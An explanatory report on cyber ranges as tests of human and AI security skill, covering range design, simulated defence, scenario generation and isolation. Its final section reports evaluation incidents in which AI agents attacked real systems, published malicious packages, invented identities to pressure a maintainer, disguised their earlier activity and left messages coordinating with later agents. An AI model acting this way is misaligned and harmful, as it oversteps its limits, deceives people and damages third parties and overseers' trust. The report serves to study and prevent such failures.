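# Cyber ranges as tests of security skill in people and learning agents

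## What is a cyber range, and what is tested in one?

A cyber range is an isolated network of virtual, physical or simulated machines, built for security exercises and tests. Soldiers, students, company security staff and, more recently, AI systems attack and defend these networks without affecting anyone's working computers. Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos (2019) reviewed 100 papers in *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds* and found the term used loosely, for anything from a university lab to a classified military facility. Some writers meant only virtual machines, while others included physical equipment.

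*Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) describes a small cyber range. Its network consists of a server room, a laboratory, a meeting room and a control room. The laboratory holds two laptops and a mobile phone, and the phone moves to the meeting room at a set time. The defenders work inside the network for a while and then go offline. The attackers arrive later, from the public internet. The organisers can plant particular weaknesses beforehand, so they know what there is to find.

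The exercise most similar to a cyber range is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained puzzle in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can mark the answer by comparing two strings. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, relied on these challenges at first and then began building ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains why in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A typical challenge is a handful of Linux containers (sealed-off software environments) on one flat network, so a quick scan reveals all of them. It has few false trails and rarely any monitoring that could catch the intruder, and the only result is pass or fail. A good range has firewalls between its parts, several operating systems, and some machines that are no use to the intruder. It also tests for outcomes other than finding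 a string, such as whether stolen data left the network.

Ghanem concedes that a designer could add most of this to a capture-the-flag challenge, so the distinction between the two is partly a matter of convention. It still matters in practice, because someone can be good at each skill separately but bad at combining them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests whether AI systems can combine them, using eight company-like ranges and 156 internal machines. The system has to find a way in from outside, establish a foothold, explore, and then compromise one machine after another.

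A live network is fully realistic, but testing on it can do real damage. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that a real network usually matters to somebody's operations, and that a program learning by trial and error will make mistakes. Tests on a range can also be repeated. The operators of Crate, a range that belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency, can save a snapshot of every machine and restore it so that the next attempt starts from the same position. The program that plays the attacker in Crate also logs which of its actions succeeded. Researchers can check a defender's actions against this log, which they could not get from a real intruder.

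### The teams and the stages of an intrusion

In an exercise, the red team attacks and the blue team defends. In the scheme that Yamin and colleagues describe, a white team designs the scenario and sets the rules, and a green team builds the machines and repairs them when they crash. Some exercises add a yellow team, which plays the ordinary staff and produces the everyday traffic that both sides have to deal with. But researchers who train automated defenders usually call the simulated users "green agents", so "organisers" and "simulated users" are safer terms.

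The exercise lasts a few hours or days, but preparing and rehearsing it can take months, so researchers have turned towards generating networks automatically. Programs can also take over a team's role, and interest in this has grown since about 2014.

What the red team does follows a rough sequence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI attackers, has a typical list of seven stages:

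1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker gathers information about the target.
2. **Initial access.** The attacker gets into one machine and so has a foothold, a first point of access inside the network.
3. **Persistence.** The attacker makes that access stable, so as not to lose it at once.
4. **Credential access.** The attacker obtains passwords or other proofs of identity that belong to legitimate users.
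5. **Privilege escalation.** The attacker gains higher rights on a machine, such as an administrator's.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attacker goes from one machine to others.
7. **Objective.** The attacker achieves the purpose of the intrusion, often control of the whole network.

Other lists also include avoiding detection and removing data. The order is only a guide, because an attacker who reaches a new machine has to look around again and may have to go back and try another route.

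Many ranges leave out the beginning of an attack. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and in a Canadian experiment described below, the attacker starts with control of one machine. Success in such a range is evidence about the later stages of an attack, but little evidence of whether the same attacker could have got in.

### Simulated and emulated ranges

An emulated range runs real operating systems and services, usually on virtual machines. A simulated range runs none of these and instead represents the network as an abstract computer model. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes each simulated machine as an object whose variables record its condition. Compromising a machine therefore only changes a value in memory. CybORG, the simulator behind much of the research on automated defence, works as a finite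 state machine, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). The model is always in one of a very large number of states, and an action moves it to another state if the action's precondition holds.

Simulation is attractive because it is fast. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, trained an attacking program to reach the server that controls logins for a small network. Training on the emulated network took between 7 and 20 days, depending on the method, because each action runs in real time and the network must be reset after every attempt. In a simulated copy of the same network, training took on average about 6, 17 and 26 minutes with three methods.

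However, the researchers generated the simulated copy from recordings of the emulated network, and collecting enough recordings took roughly as long as training directly on that network. Ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough copy. The simulator saves time mainly when researchers later train again with other methods or goals.

The other drawback of simulation is lower fidelity, meaning that the range matches the real networks it represents less closely. A simulator may offer the attacker one action called "network discovery", where a real red team would choose among more than ten, each dependent on how the network is set up. Li and colleagues argue that a program trained on the single abstract action cannot operate on a real network. CybORG similarly lacks some of the actions a human defender would have, and in Yawning Titan, a still more abstract simulator, the actions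 hardly correspond to real ones. Hicks and colleagues warn that a program may learn to rely on simulator artefacts, which are quirks of the model, and so do very well in the simulator but behave unpredictably elsewhere.

Emulation isn't the better choice for every purpose. *CyGym* (2025), which presents its own simulator, objects that emulation produces large amounts of data with no direct bearing on the contest between attacker and defender. Emulation can also be too slow. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defending programs that checked Crate's virtual machines for new events every 30 seconds. The programs needed 2 million training steps, which at that pace would have taken nearly two years on one emulated network, not counting resets. The researchers therefore trained the programs in simulation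 and tested them in emulation, an approach known as sim-to-real transfer.

### Defence as a control task

In a control task, a person or agent acts on a running network step by step, and each action changes what follows. The main example is defending a network during an attack. Unlike a puzzle, the network keeps changing while the defender thinks.

Researchers usually write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the network is in some state *s*, which covers everything that is true of it, including which machines the attacker holds. The defender chooses an action *a*, and the network moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The defender then receives a reward *r* (a cost is a negative reward) and an observation. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the network got there.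 The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Partially observable" means that the defender never sees *s* itself. It would be too large to take in, since a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte. The defender sees a summary, which in some simulators is as little as one bit per machine showing whether a monitoring tool has detected a compromise. The summary can also be wrong. When Nyberg and colleagues ran their network with no attacker, they still got false alerts, at a rate of 1.7% per time step for each kind of attack step they tracked. The rate was 3.3% with simulated users at work.

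The rewards define good defence. Hicks and colleagues give typical values of −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. A defender that restores a machine whenever it suspects an attack therefore loses points even when nobody is attacking.

Nyberg and colleagues, for example, rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stays unaltered) and availability (the machine stays usable). They rated the payroll server 2, 5 and 5. At every step, the defender receives a penalty of 7, the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings, if the attacker controls the server, and a penalty of 2.5, half the availability rating, if the defender has isolated it from other parts of the network.

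Suppose an alert about the payroll server appears with an hour, or 120 steps, to go. Isolating the server for the rest of the hour brings a certain penalty of 300. Waiting brings no penalty if the alert is false, but a penalty of 840 if the attacker takes the server at once and keeps it. If the defender had to make a final decision immediately, and isolation were sure to work, isolating would have the lower expected penalty only when the chance of a real takeover was above 300/840, or about 36%. For the file server, with ratings of 2, 2 and 4, the threshold is 50%, so the right response to an identical alert depends on the machine.

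But the defender can wait before deciding, which makes the task a series of decisions. Waiting thirty seconds may bring a second alert that makes the case clear, but it may also give the attacker time to take over the server and move on to others. Isolating a machine also affects later steps, sometimes in unexpected ways. In an early version of the Crate set-up, isolation also blocked the machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it.

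Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, whose work Hicks and colleagues cite, simplify the problem further. Their defender can only keep watching or stop and intervene at each step, so it only has to decide when to intervene. Fuller versions also simplify a good deal. Many simulators have the attacker and defender take turns, but on real networks they act at the same time, and a defensive action may take seconds or many minutes.

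The attacker also faces a control task, in which the hidden state is the unknown network. Li and colleagues gave their attacking program 100 points for reaching its target and deducted points for every action, so the shortest route scored best.

### Two kinds of learning agent

A learning agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Cyber ranges host two kinds, which have different requirements for the range.

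Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The agent typically starts with no knowledge of the network or of what its actions do, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher total rewards. Hicks and colleagues see this independence from human knowledge as an advantage in security, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when they designed a system. Training takes an enormous number of attempts, so these agents mostly train in simulated ranges, where they usually choose from a short list of actions.

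A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the model plans, uses a tool, examines the result and revises the plan, while a memory carries information from one round to the next. Such an agent has already learned a great deal about computers from text. It can use the same tools as a human expert and needs no training in the range itself, but the range has to be rich enough to be worth exploring.

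Ghanem found that some existing cyber ranges were too closely tailored to the reinforcement-learning agents of the early 2020s, while ranges for human trainees tended to demonstrate one particular weakness and give trainees little else to do.

### From military ranges to AI evaluation

Before about 2008, most published work concerned general-purpose security testbeds. That changed with large state projects. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the National Cyber Range, initially as a closely instrumented network of fewer than 1,000 nodes on which the military could test whether its cyber tools worked. By 2015 it was hosting 47 events a year, and Costa and colleagues quote a Defense Department figure of 15,000 "high-fidelity nodes" for its capacity. Sweden has used the Crate range since 2008 for technical tests and for national and international exercises.

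Training ranges developed at the same time as these. In the Michigan Cyber Range, trainees worked on the networks of four buildings in a fictional town called Alphaville. Locked Shields, an annual NATO exercise, uses a new scenario each year, for only two days, because people learn less from a scenario they already know.

Simulators for learning agents came next. *CyGIL* (2021) listed only a few, including CybORG, presented in 2020 as work in progress, and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim (2021). CybORG later became the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for automated defenders.

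Ranges have been used to evaluate language models even more recently. AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, at first by questioning them in chat, then with capture-the-flag challenges and then with ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. That range had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI then built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The paper reports that both models, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed.

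## How are range networks generated and varied automatically?

Building a range by hand takes so long that organisers tend to reuse existing ones, but people learn less from a familiar scenario. Nakata and Otsuka (2021), in *CyExec∗*, give two reasons for this: teams working on the same scenario in one room pick up hints from each other, and past participants publish solutions online. Similarly, a learning agent trained on a single network may learn to defend only that one.

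Designers usually vary range networks through procedural generation, in which a program builds many different networks from rules and random choices. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* found 107 relevant studies from 2010 to 2025 on scenario languages, generators and platforms. Building a usable range takes five steps. A designer describes the network, a program checks the description, other software deploys the machines, a test shows whether participants can complete the exercise, and the operators save the starting state so they can restore it.

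### Describing a network and checking the description

The virtual scenario description language (VSDL) of Costa and colleagues divides a scenario into nodes, meaning machines, and networks. The designer writes statements about each and can leave out whatever doesn't matter. In the example scenario with the laboratory and the travelling phone, the phone must have a disk of at most 8 GB, a processor no faster than 2 GHz, and one of two versions of Android. The designer omits its files because they are irrelevant. Statements about networks cover details such as addresses, internet access and firewall rules. Statements can also depend on time. For example, the phone's connection to the laboratory switches off at some time *t* of less than 40 minutes.

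The designer plants a weakness by naming an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue of software flaws. The VSDL compiler looks up which software versions have that flaw and replaces the designer's statement with a requirement to install one of them.

The compiler then turns the description into logical constraints on whole numbers. It adds the limits of the available hardware and general rules, such as that two machines on the same network cannot share an address. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the description either contradicts itself or requires more hardware than is available. The designer can find out which by running the solver again without the hardware limits.

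The paper contains a contradiction of this kind, presumably a misprint. In the printed constraints for the laboratory network, the two inequality signs that bound the addresses are reversed, so the address of any connected machine would have to be at or below the bottom of the range and also at or above the top. Since one laptop has a fixed address in the middle, a solver would reject the scenario.

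When a solution exists, the solver tends to return the one with the smallest numbers allowed. For a server whose disk must be larger than 200 GB, or 204,800 MB, it returned 204,801 MB. It set the phone to leave the laboratory after one minute, and could equally have set minute zero, in which case the phone would never have been there. Costa and colleagues attribute this to the designer, who has "underspecified" the scenario. The solver can only guarantee that the network fits the written description, so a designer who wants a more interesting scenario has to specify it.

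### Deploying the network and testing the exercise

VSDL's translator converts the solution into scripts for two standard tools. Packer prepares a disk image for each machine, with its operating system and software, and Terraform creates the machines and their connections on a cloud platform. The translator writes a separate Terraform script for each moment the network changes, and a scheduler runs each one at the scheduled time. The phone scenario needs one script for the start and another for minute one.

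A network can run correctly and still be useless as an exercise, for instance because the attacker has no route to the target. Costa and colleagues left this problem for later work and acknowledged that making participants exploit the weaknesses in a planned order is "not trivial".

*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) addresses the problem that a generated scenario can look plausible but not work. A language model turns a request in ordinary English into a structured file of hosts, services and challenge steps, which ScenarioForge treats only as a proposal. Conventional code then tries to match each item to a catalogue of installed resources, and reports a failure if an item has no match. It also orders the steps so that each comes after those that supply what it needs, such as a password, a file or access to another machine. If the steps depend on each other in a circle, it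 rejects the scenario.

ScenarioForge then deploys the network on an emulator called CORE and checks that the services are running and the necessary files are in place. Where a firewall is supposed to separate two parts of the network, it also checks that a permitted machine can get through and that a sample of forbidden machines cannot.

The researchers put 226 scenarios through this process, with 867 steps in total. Half of the scenarios had four steps, and the longest had ten. All 226 passed every stage, partly because the researchers had already validated the catalogue the scenarios drew on and had left out ten entries that needed outside online services.

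A separate benchmark of 50 new requests is a better guide to how ScenarioForge handles new ideas. Using it, both GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3.8 produced network definitions that CORE could build in all 50 cases. When the researchers started these networks, 47 of GPT's and 46 of Qwen's passed the checks on the first attempt. One failure was due to a temporary fault in the emulator. The other networks passed after the researchers replaced some resources with ones that had already run on the same type of machine.

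GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse without ScenarioForge. When asked only for a CORE file, it produced a buildable network in 4 of 50 cases, and 35 of its files loaded as empty networks. An example of the file's structure raised the number of buildable networks to 28, and further guidance on vocabulary and software raised it to 41.

"Validated" has a limited meaning here because ScenarioForge's solution script can carry out only some kinds of step automatically. It leaves the steps that exploit a real software flaw, 457 of the 867, to a participant or a separate attack tool. For these steps, the checks show that the vulnerable service is running and ready for an attack, but not that an attack succeeds.

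The last step is saving the network's starting state. Crate's operators restore snapshots of virtual machines. With containers, operators can instead discard the old ones and build new ones. Acosta and colleagues store each scenario's random seed, final specification and test records in one bundle, which others can use to rebuild the scenario. With the software already downloaded, building and testing a network from its specification took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes.

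### Producing many different networks

With VSDL and similar languages, each specification yields one scenario, so a designer who wants a hundred scenarios has to write a hundred specifications. The simplest solution is to specify minimum and maximum values instead of fixed ones. *SCORPION Cyber Range* (Nespoli, Albaladejo-González and colleagues, 2024) describes a teaching platform that works this way. The instructor picks an environment, such as a smart home or an industrial control system, and one of three levels of complexity. Each combination has its own rule setting the limits. In the paper's example of a simple smart home, the generator creates 1 or 2 subnetworks and 3 to 10 devices, chosen from a list that includes laptops, smart TVs and sensors. Each device has a 10% chance of being an attacker and a 10% chance of being a victim, and is otherwise neutral.

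Random choices like these can produce a pointless exercise. If the generator drew the roles independently, only about 5% of three-device homes would contain both an attacker and a victim (1 − 2 × 0.9³ + 0.8³), and only 41% of ten-device homes would. SCORPION therefore checks the draw for inconsistencies, such as a network made up entirely of attackers or a victim with no weakness. It then places the routers and switches one at a time, linking each new one to a random earlier one, and attaches the remaining devices to them at random. Teachers and students who watched a video demonstration rated the platform 4.57 out of 5 for usefulness, but their ratings are weak evidence about whether random networks teach people more.

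ALPACA, a system from 2019, starts from the weaknesses instead of the layout. As Nespoli and colleagues explain, its planning program searches a database of weaknesses for every sequence that would take an attacker to a chosen target. The designer can set conditions, such as a minimum number of steps or the use of a particular weakness. ALPACA combines the qualifying sequences into a lattice, a map of linked weaknesses, and builds a virtual machine that contains them all. Each weakness is therefore part of a possible attack, but the attacker can't practice moving through a network because there is only one machine.

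To create scenarios that differ in detail but teach the same thing, Nakata and Otsuka's CyExec∗ keeps the milestones of an attack fixed and varies the routes between them. For example, malware might arrive by email or from a rogue website, but the next stage begins from the same position either way. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back, and each path through it is one scenario. The options at each stage multiply, so two ways of delivering the malware and two ways of exploiting a server make four scenarios. The researchers tested these four, and all of them ran.

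Because CyExec∗ uses containers, it can run many copies at once. With six containers running, it used less than half the memory and less than a third of the processor load that SecGen, an older generator based on virtual machines, needed for one machine. The researchers also meant to test whether students learned more from randomised scenarios, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from gathering a class.

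*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a generator that varies the network and the attacker's task separately, starting with the network. The designer specifies the general layout and the number of subsystems of each kind, for example one group of clients with a server, one set of small cooperating services and one login service. A model finder, a program similar to VSDL's solver, then lists every arrangement that obeys the rules, whereas VSDL would return only one.

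The storyline comes second, and its method comes from video games, in which a player has to find a key before passing a locked door. Here a lock is a barrier in the network, and a key might be a set of login details. Skandylas and Asplund work through a small example with three routers, each with its own subsystem:

1. The generator puts a lock between the bottom router and the other two.
2. It removes the lock for a moment, so that the network falls into two separate pieces.
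3. It picks one piece at random, in this case the top one, and places the attacker's starting point there.
4. It places the key in the same piece and puts the lock back.
5. It places the objective in the bottom subsystem, behind the lock.

If the generator had picked the bottom piece in step 3, it would have put both the start and the key there. Either way, the attacker can reach the key without passing the lock. With several locks, the generator repeats the procedure, treating everything the attacker can already reach as one larger piece. It then works out which machines the attacker has to compromise, and in what order, to obtain each key.

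Skandylas and Asplund released 100,000 generated networks and software that can run a scenario either as a simulation or on virtual machines. They used old systems with long-known flaws to make the collection less useful to real attackers. Generation time grows faster than the number of networks. Generating 25 networks took 46 seconds and generating 125 took 1,000 seconds, almost all of it spent on the storyline.

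### Tracing a generator by hand

In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) trained defenders using a simpler generator that varies the simulated network from CAGE 2, the second CAGE challenge. The original network has 13 hosts in three subnets (user, enterprise, and operational), with the most important server in the operational subnet.

Suppose the bounds are 2 to 3 subnets and 4 to 6 hosts. One run could go as follows.

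1. **Number of subnets.** The generator draws 2. Its loop counts from zero, so it will make three subnets, numbered 0, 1 and 2.
2. **Number of hosts.** The lower limit is whichever is larger, the number of subnets drawn or the minimum number of hosts. Here that is 4, so the generator draws from 4 to 6 and gets 6.
3. **Subnet types.** It draws a type for each subnet at random: user, operational, user.
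4. **Hosts.** It fills the subnets with hosts of random types. The published steps leave open how to divide the hosts, so let the split be 3, 2 and 1.
5. **Special subnets.** From subnets 1 and 2 it picks one at random as the enterprise subnet, say subnet 2. The operational subnet has to come from those left over, so it is subnet 1.
6. **Agents.** It puts the attacker on the first host of subnet 0, the defender on the first host of the enterprise subnet, and a simulated user on a random host.

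Without step 5, most networks would lack a kind of subnet the contest needs, because three independent draws of a type produce one subnet of each kind only 6 times in 27. Step 5 also requires the lower bound in the first step to be greater than 1. If the generator drew 1, it would use its only candidate for the enterprise subnet and have none left for the operational one.

### What varied training did to the defenders

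Ramamurthy and Dhir first showed how badly a defender can do when it has trained on only one network. They took a strong CAGE 2 defender from Cardiff University, trained on the original network, and shuffled the order in which the hosts appeared in its input, leaving the network itself unchanged. Scores in this simulator are penalties, so zero is best. The defender's average score fell from −13 to −699 against an attacker called B-Line, and from −16 to −521 against another called Meander. It had evidently learned which position in the list to watch and very little about the machines.

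Their own defender receives the network as a graph of connected machines, which has no order to shuffle, so its scores stayed at −42 against B-Line and −20 against Meander. The specialist was still better on the original network, and much better against B-Line.

The researchers then trained several versions of their defender on between 4 and 1,024 generated networks. The weakest version and the one they judged best overall had these average scores over 100 steps:

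| Number of networks | Weakest version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −36 | −34 |
| 16 | −58 | −53 |
| 64 | −394 | −29 |
| 128 | −431 | −48 |
| 256 | −813 | −132 |
| 1,024 | −876 | −178 |

The better version uses a more powerful design and learns to represent networks before learning to defend them. Ramamurthy and Dhir call its results comparable to the Cardiff defender's for up to 128 networks. That seems generous, given an average of −48 against −13 and −16. Both versions got clearly worse beyond 128 networks. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. The training budget of 2 million steps, spread evenly, allows about 20 attempts at each of 1,024 networks, compared with 5,000 at each of four.

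In another test, the network changed halfway through an attack. The specialist Cardiff defender was soon losing about 2.8 points per step, close to the maximum of 3. A defender trained on eight networks, including the new one, went from losing about 0.7 points per step to losing between 1.2 and 1.3.

The comparison with earlier graph-based defenders is harder to interpret because the agents trained on different networks. Ramamurthy and Dhir's defender trained on all seven test networks, which had 10 to 16 hosts, while each of its seven rivals trained on only one size. Across the seven networks, their defender averaged −17 and the rivals averaged between −55 and −76. On the size it had trained on, a rival scored between −19 and −36. The new defender needed 3 to 10 times as much training as other leading agents, but it can defend many networks after training once.

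### What generation can fail to deliver

Generated scenarios can be impossible to complete. The lock-and-key method prevents this in simulation by never putting a key behind its own lock. On virtual machines, Skandylas and Asplund also require that every weakness have a working attack, and that carrying it out not crash a machine or cut a connection. The generator cannot check either condition from the layout alone, so someone has to try the attacks.

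A shortcut can also make a scenario too easy. In the CyExec∗ test, the server ran seven vulnerable applications whichever route the generator had selected, and a successful attack on any of them gave the same complete control. Nakata and Otsuka left them all running because they did not interfere with the scenario. But a participant could ignore the intended weakness and use another, and two teams with supposedly different scenarios could share a solution. Switching off the unneeded applications would prevent this, and the researchers mention that option for organisers who want a simpler exercise. ScenarioForge's tests of forbidden connections guard against another kind of shortcut, a route through the network that the designer meant to block.

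It is hard to keep difficulty even across generated networks. Skandylas and Asplund measure difficulty by the average number of tasks an attacker needs to complete, which rises with the size of the network and the number of locks and objectives. This measure is easy to calculate, but it counts trivial and hard tasks equally. Ramamurthy and Dhir had to rescale their rewards because a defender can lose three times as much reward on a network with three operational servers as on a network with one.

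A larger network can be an easier test of defence. When the researchers enlarged the CAGE 2 network from 13 hosts to 1,000, their defender's average score against Meander was −2.4, far better than on the original network. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing an attacker that can cope with such a large network.

Finally, a generator can produce many layouts that all require the same skills. With 5 subsystems, Skandylas and Asplund's generator can make 27 layouts and 15,552 complete networks. With 12 subsystems, it can make 19,974 layouts and about 11.5 million networks. There are exactly 576 networks per layout in both cases, so all of the growth comes from new ways of connecting the subsystems. There are only three kinds of subsystem, with six weaknesses each. Apart from any flaws in the routers, an attacker who can exploit those 18 weaknesses has the technical skills for all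 11.5 million networks, although finding a way through an unfamiliar layout is also a skill. ScenarioForge has only 226 scenarios, but they draw on 294 vulnerable software images and 85 programs that generate other kinds of challenge.

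## How are ranges isolated, and what happened when isolation failed?

A range needs isolation to contain attacks that would be crimes outside it. Isolation should also block outside help, because a participant who can look up a published solution doesn't need the skill the range is supposed to test. And one run (a complete attempt from a fresh start) should leave nothing behind that could affect the next. In July 2026, AISI found that AI agents in one of its tests had attacked people outside the range and had left material online that other agents then used.

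### Layers of isolation

A simulated range needs little protection because its attacks are not real. An attack that works in an emulated range may also work on a real company's machines, so organisers put several barriers around the range.

Organisers usually isolate a range by running it on virtual machines, which share a physical computer but behave like separate ones. An intruder who takes over a virtual machine should still have no access to the physical computer. The organisers connect the virtual machines to a separate network with no route to the office network, and either block internet access or allow only certain connections.

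A range for language-model agents often needs at least one outside connection, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, advises outside testers to permit only this connection, keep its access keys outside the range, and check the configuration before every evaluation.

Monitoring software is meant to catch whatever gets past the barriers. It records the agent's commands and network traffic, and ideally stops the run when something looks wrong. Afterwards the operators reset the range, which undoes the participant's changes to the range's own machines but not any changes made elsewhere.

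The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, adds precautions to limit the damage if an agent misbehaves. Testers should give the agent short-lived passwords and keys, and practise an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on written instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

An agent in a sandbox, the general name for a sealed environment of this kind, can still learn a good deal about what lies outside it. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

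### The incident at AISI

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from its other systems, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

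On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, the earliest from 25 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
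|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, from which it might have spread to other people's software. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

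None of the agents broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. They used a connection that AISI had given them.

The separation between runs also failed. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the virtual machines could not have prevented this, because the material was on an external website.

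Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so if each run started from a clean state. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later runs built on earlier ones.

AISI attributes the incident mainly to the agent's persistence in trying to solve its task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told it to keep away from real people, because AISI had seen no clear need for such an instruction with earlier models. General security monitoring raised the alarm, and nobody had set up a system to monitor the evaluation itself.

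The mistaken prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent behaved this way despite having what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

A follow-up study in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the evaluation in simulation and partly clarified what the agent understood. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

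### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

A week before AISI's discovery, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that six had ended in unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It published the findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026).

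Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August it found a seventh run among them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic reported the complete list of four incidents in September:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. With credentials from one of them, it entered a security company's database. |
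| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. |

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

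The malicious package was available on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not noticed them either, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable in treating everything they encountered as part of the exercise. If so, an accurate prompt might have prevented the incidents. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

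The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in the record and change the information it sees. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model had looked like the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

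A better prompt would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but much less with Mythos 5. Working isolation would have stopped both models. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended.

Anthropic's failure rate of about one run in 20,000 is hard to compare with AISI's one in 12 because the samples were very different. AISI's figure comes from a single difficult evaluation in which every agent was online, while Anthropic's covers every run that might have had a connection. Even rare failures can become likely when testers run their evaluations thousands of times. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any one run has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 independent runs.

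Other developers' models were involved in similar incidents. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, noted that a Meta model had compromised another organisation's systems and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had used a sandbox misconfiguration to reach outside resources.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluation work.

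After the incident, AISI tightened control of internet access. It planned to add to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already used in other evaluations. Staff would have to justify giving an agent internet access, which until then had been standard in cyber tests.

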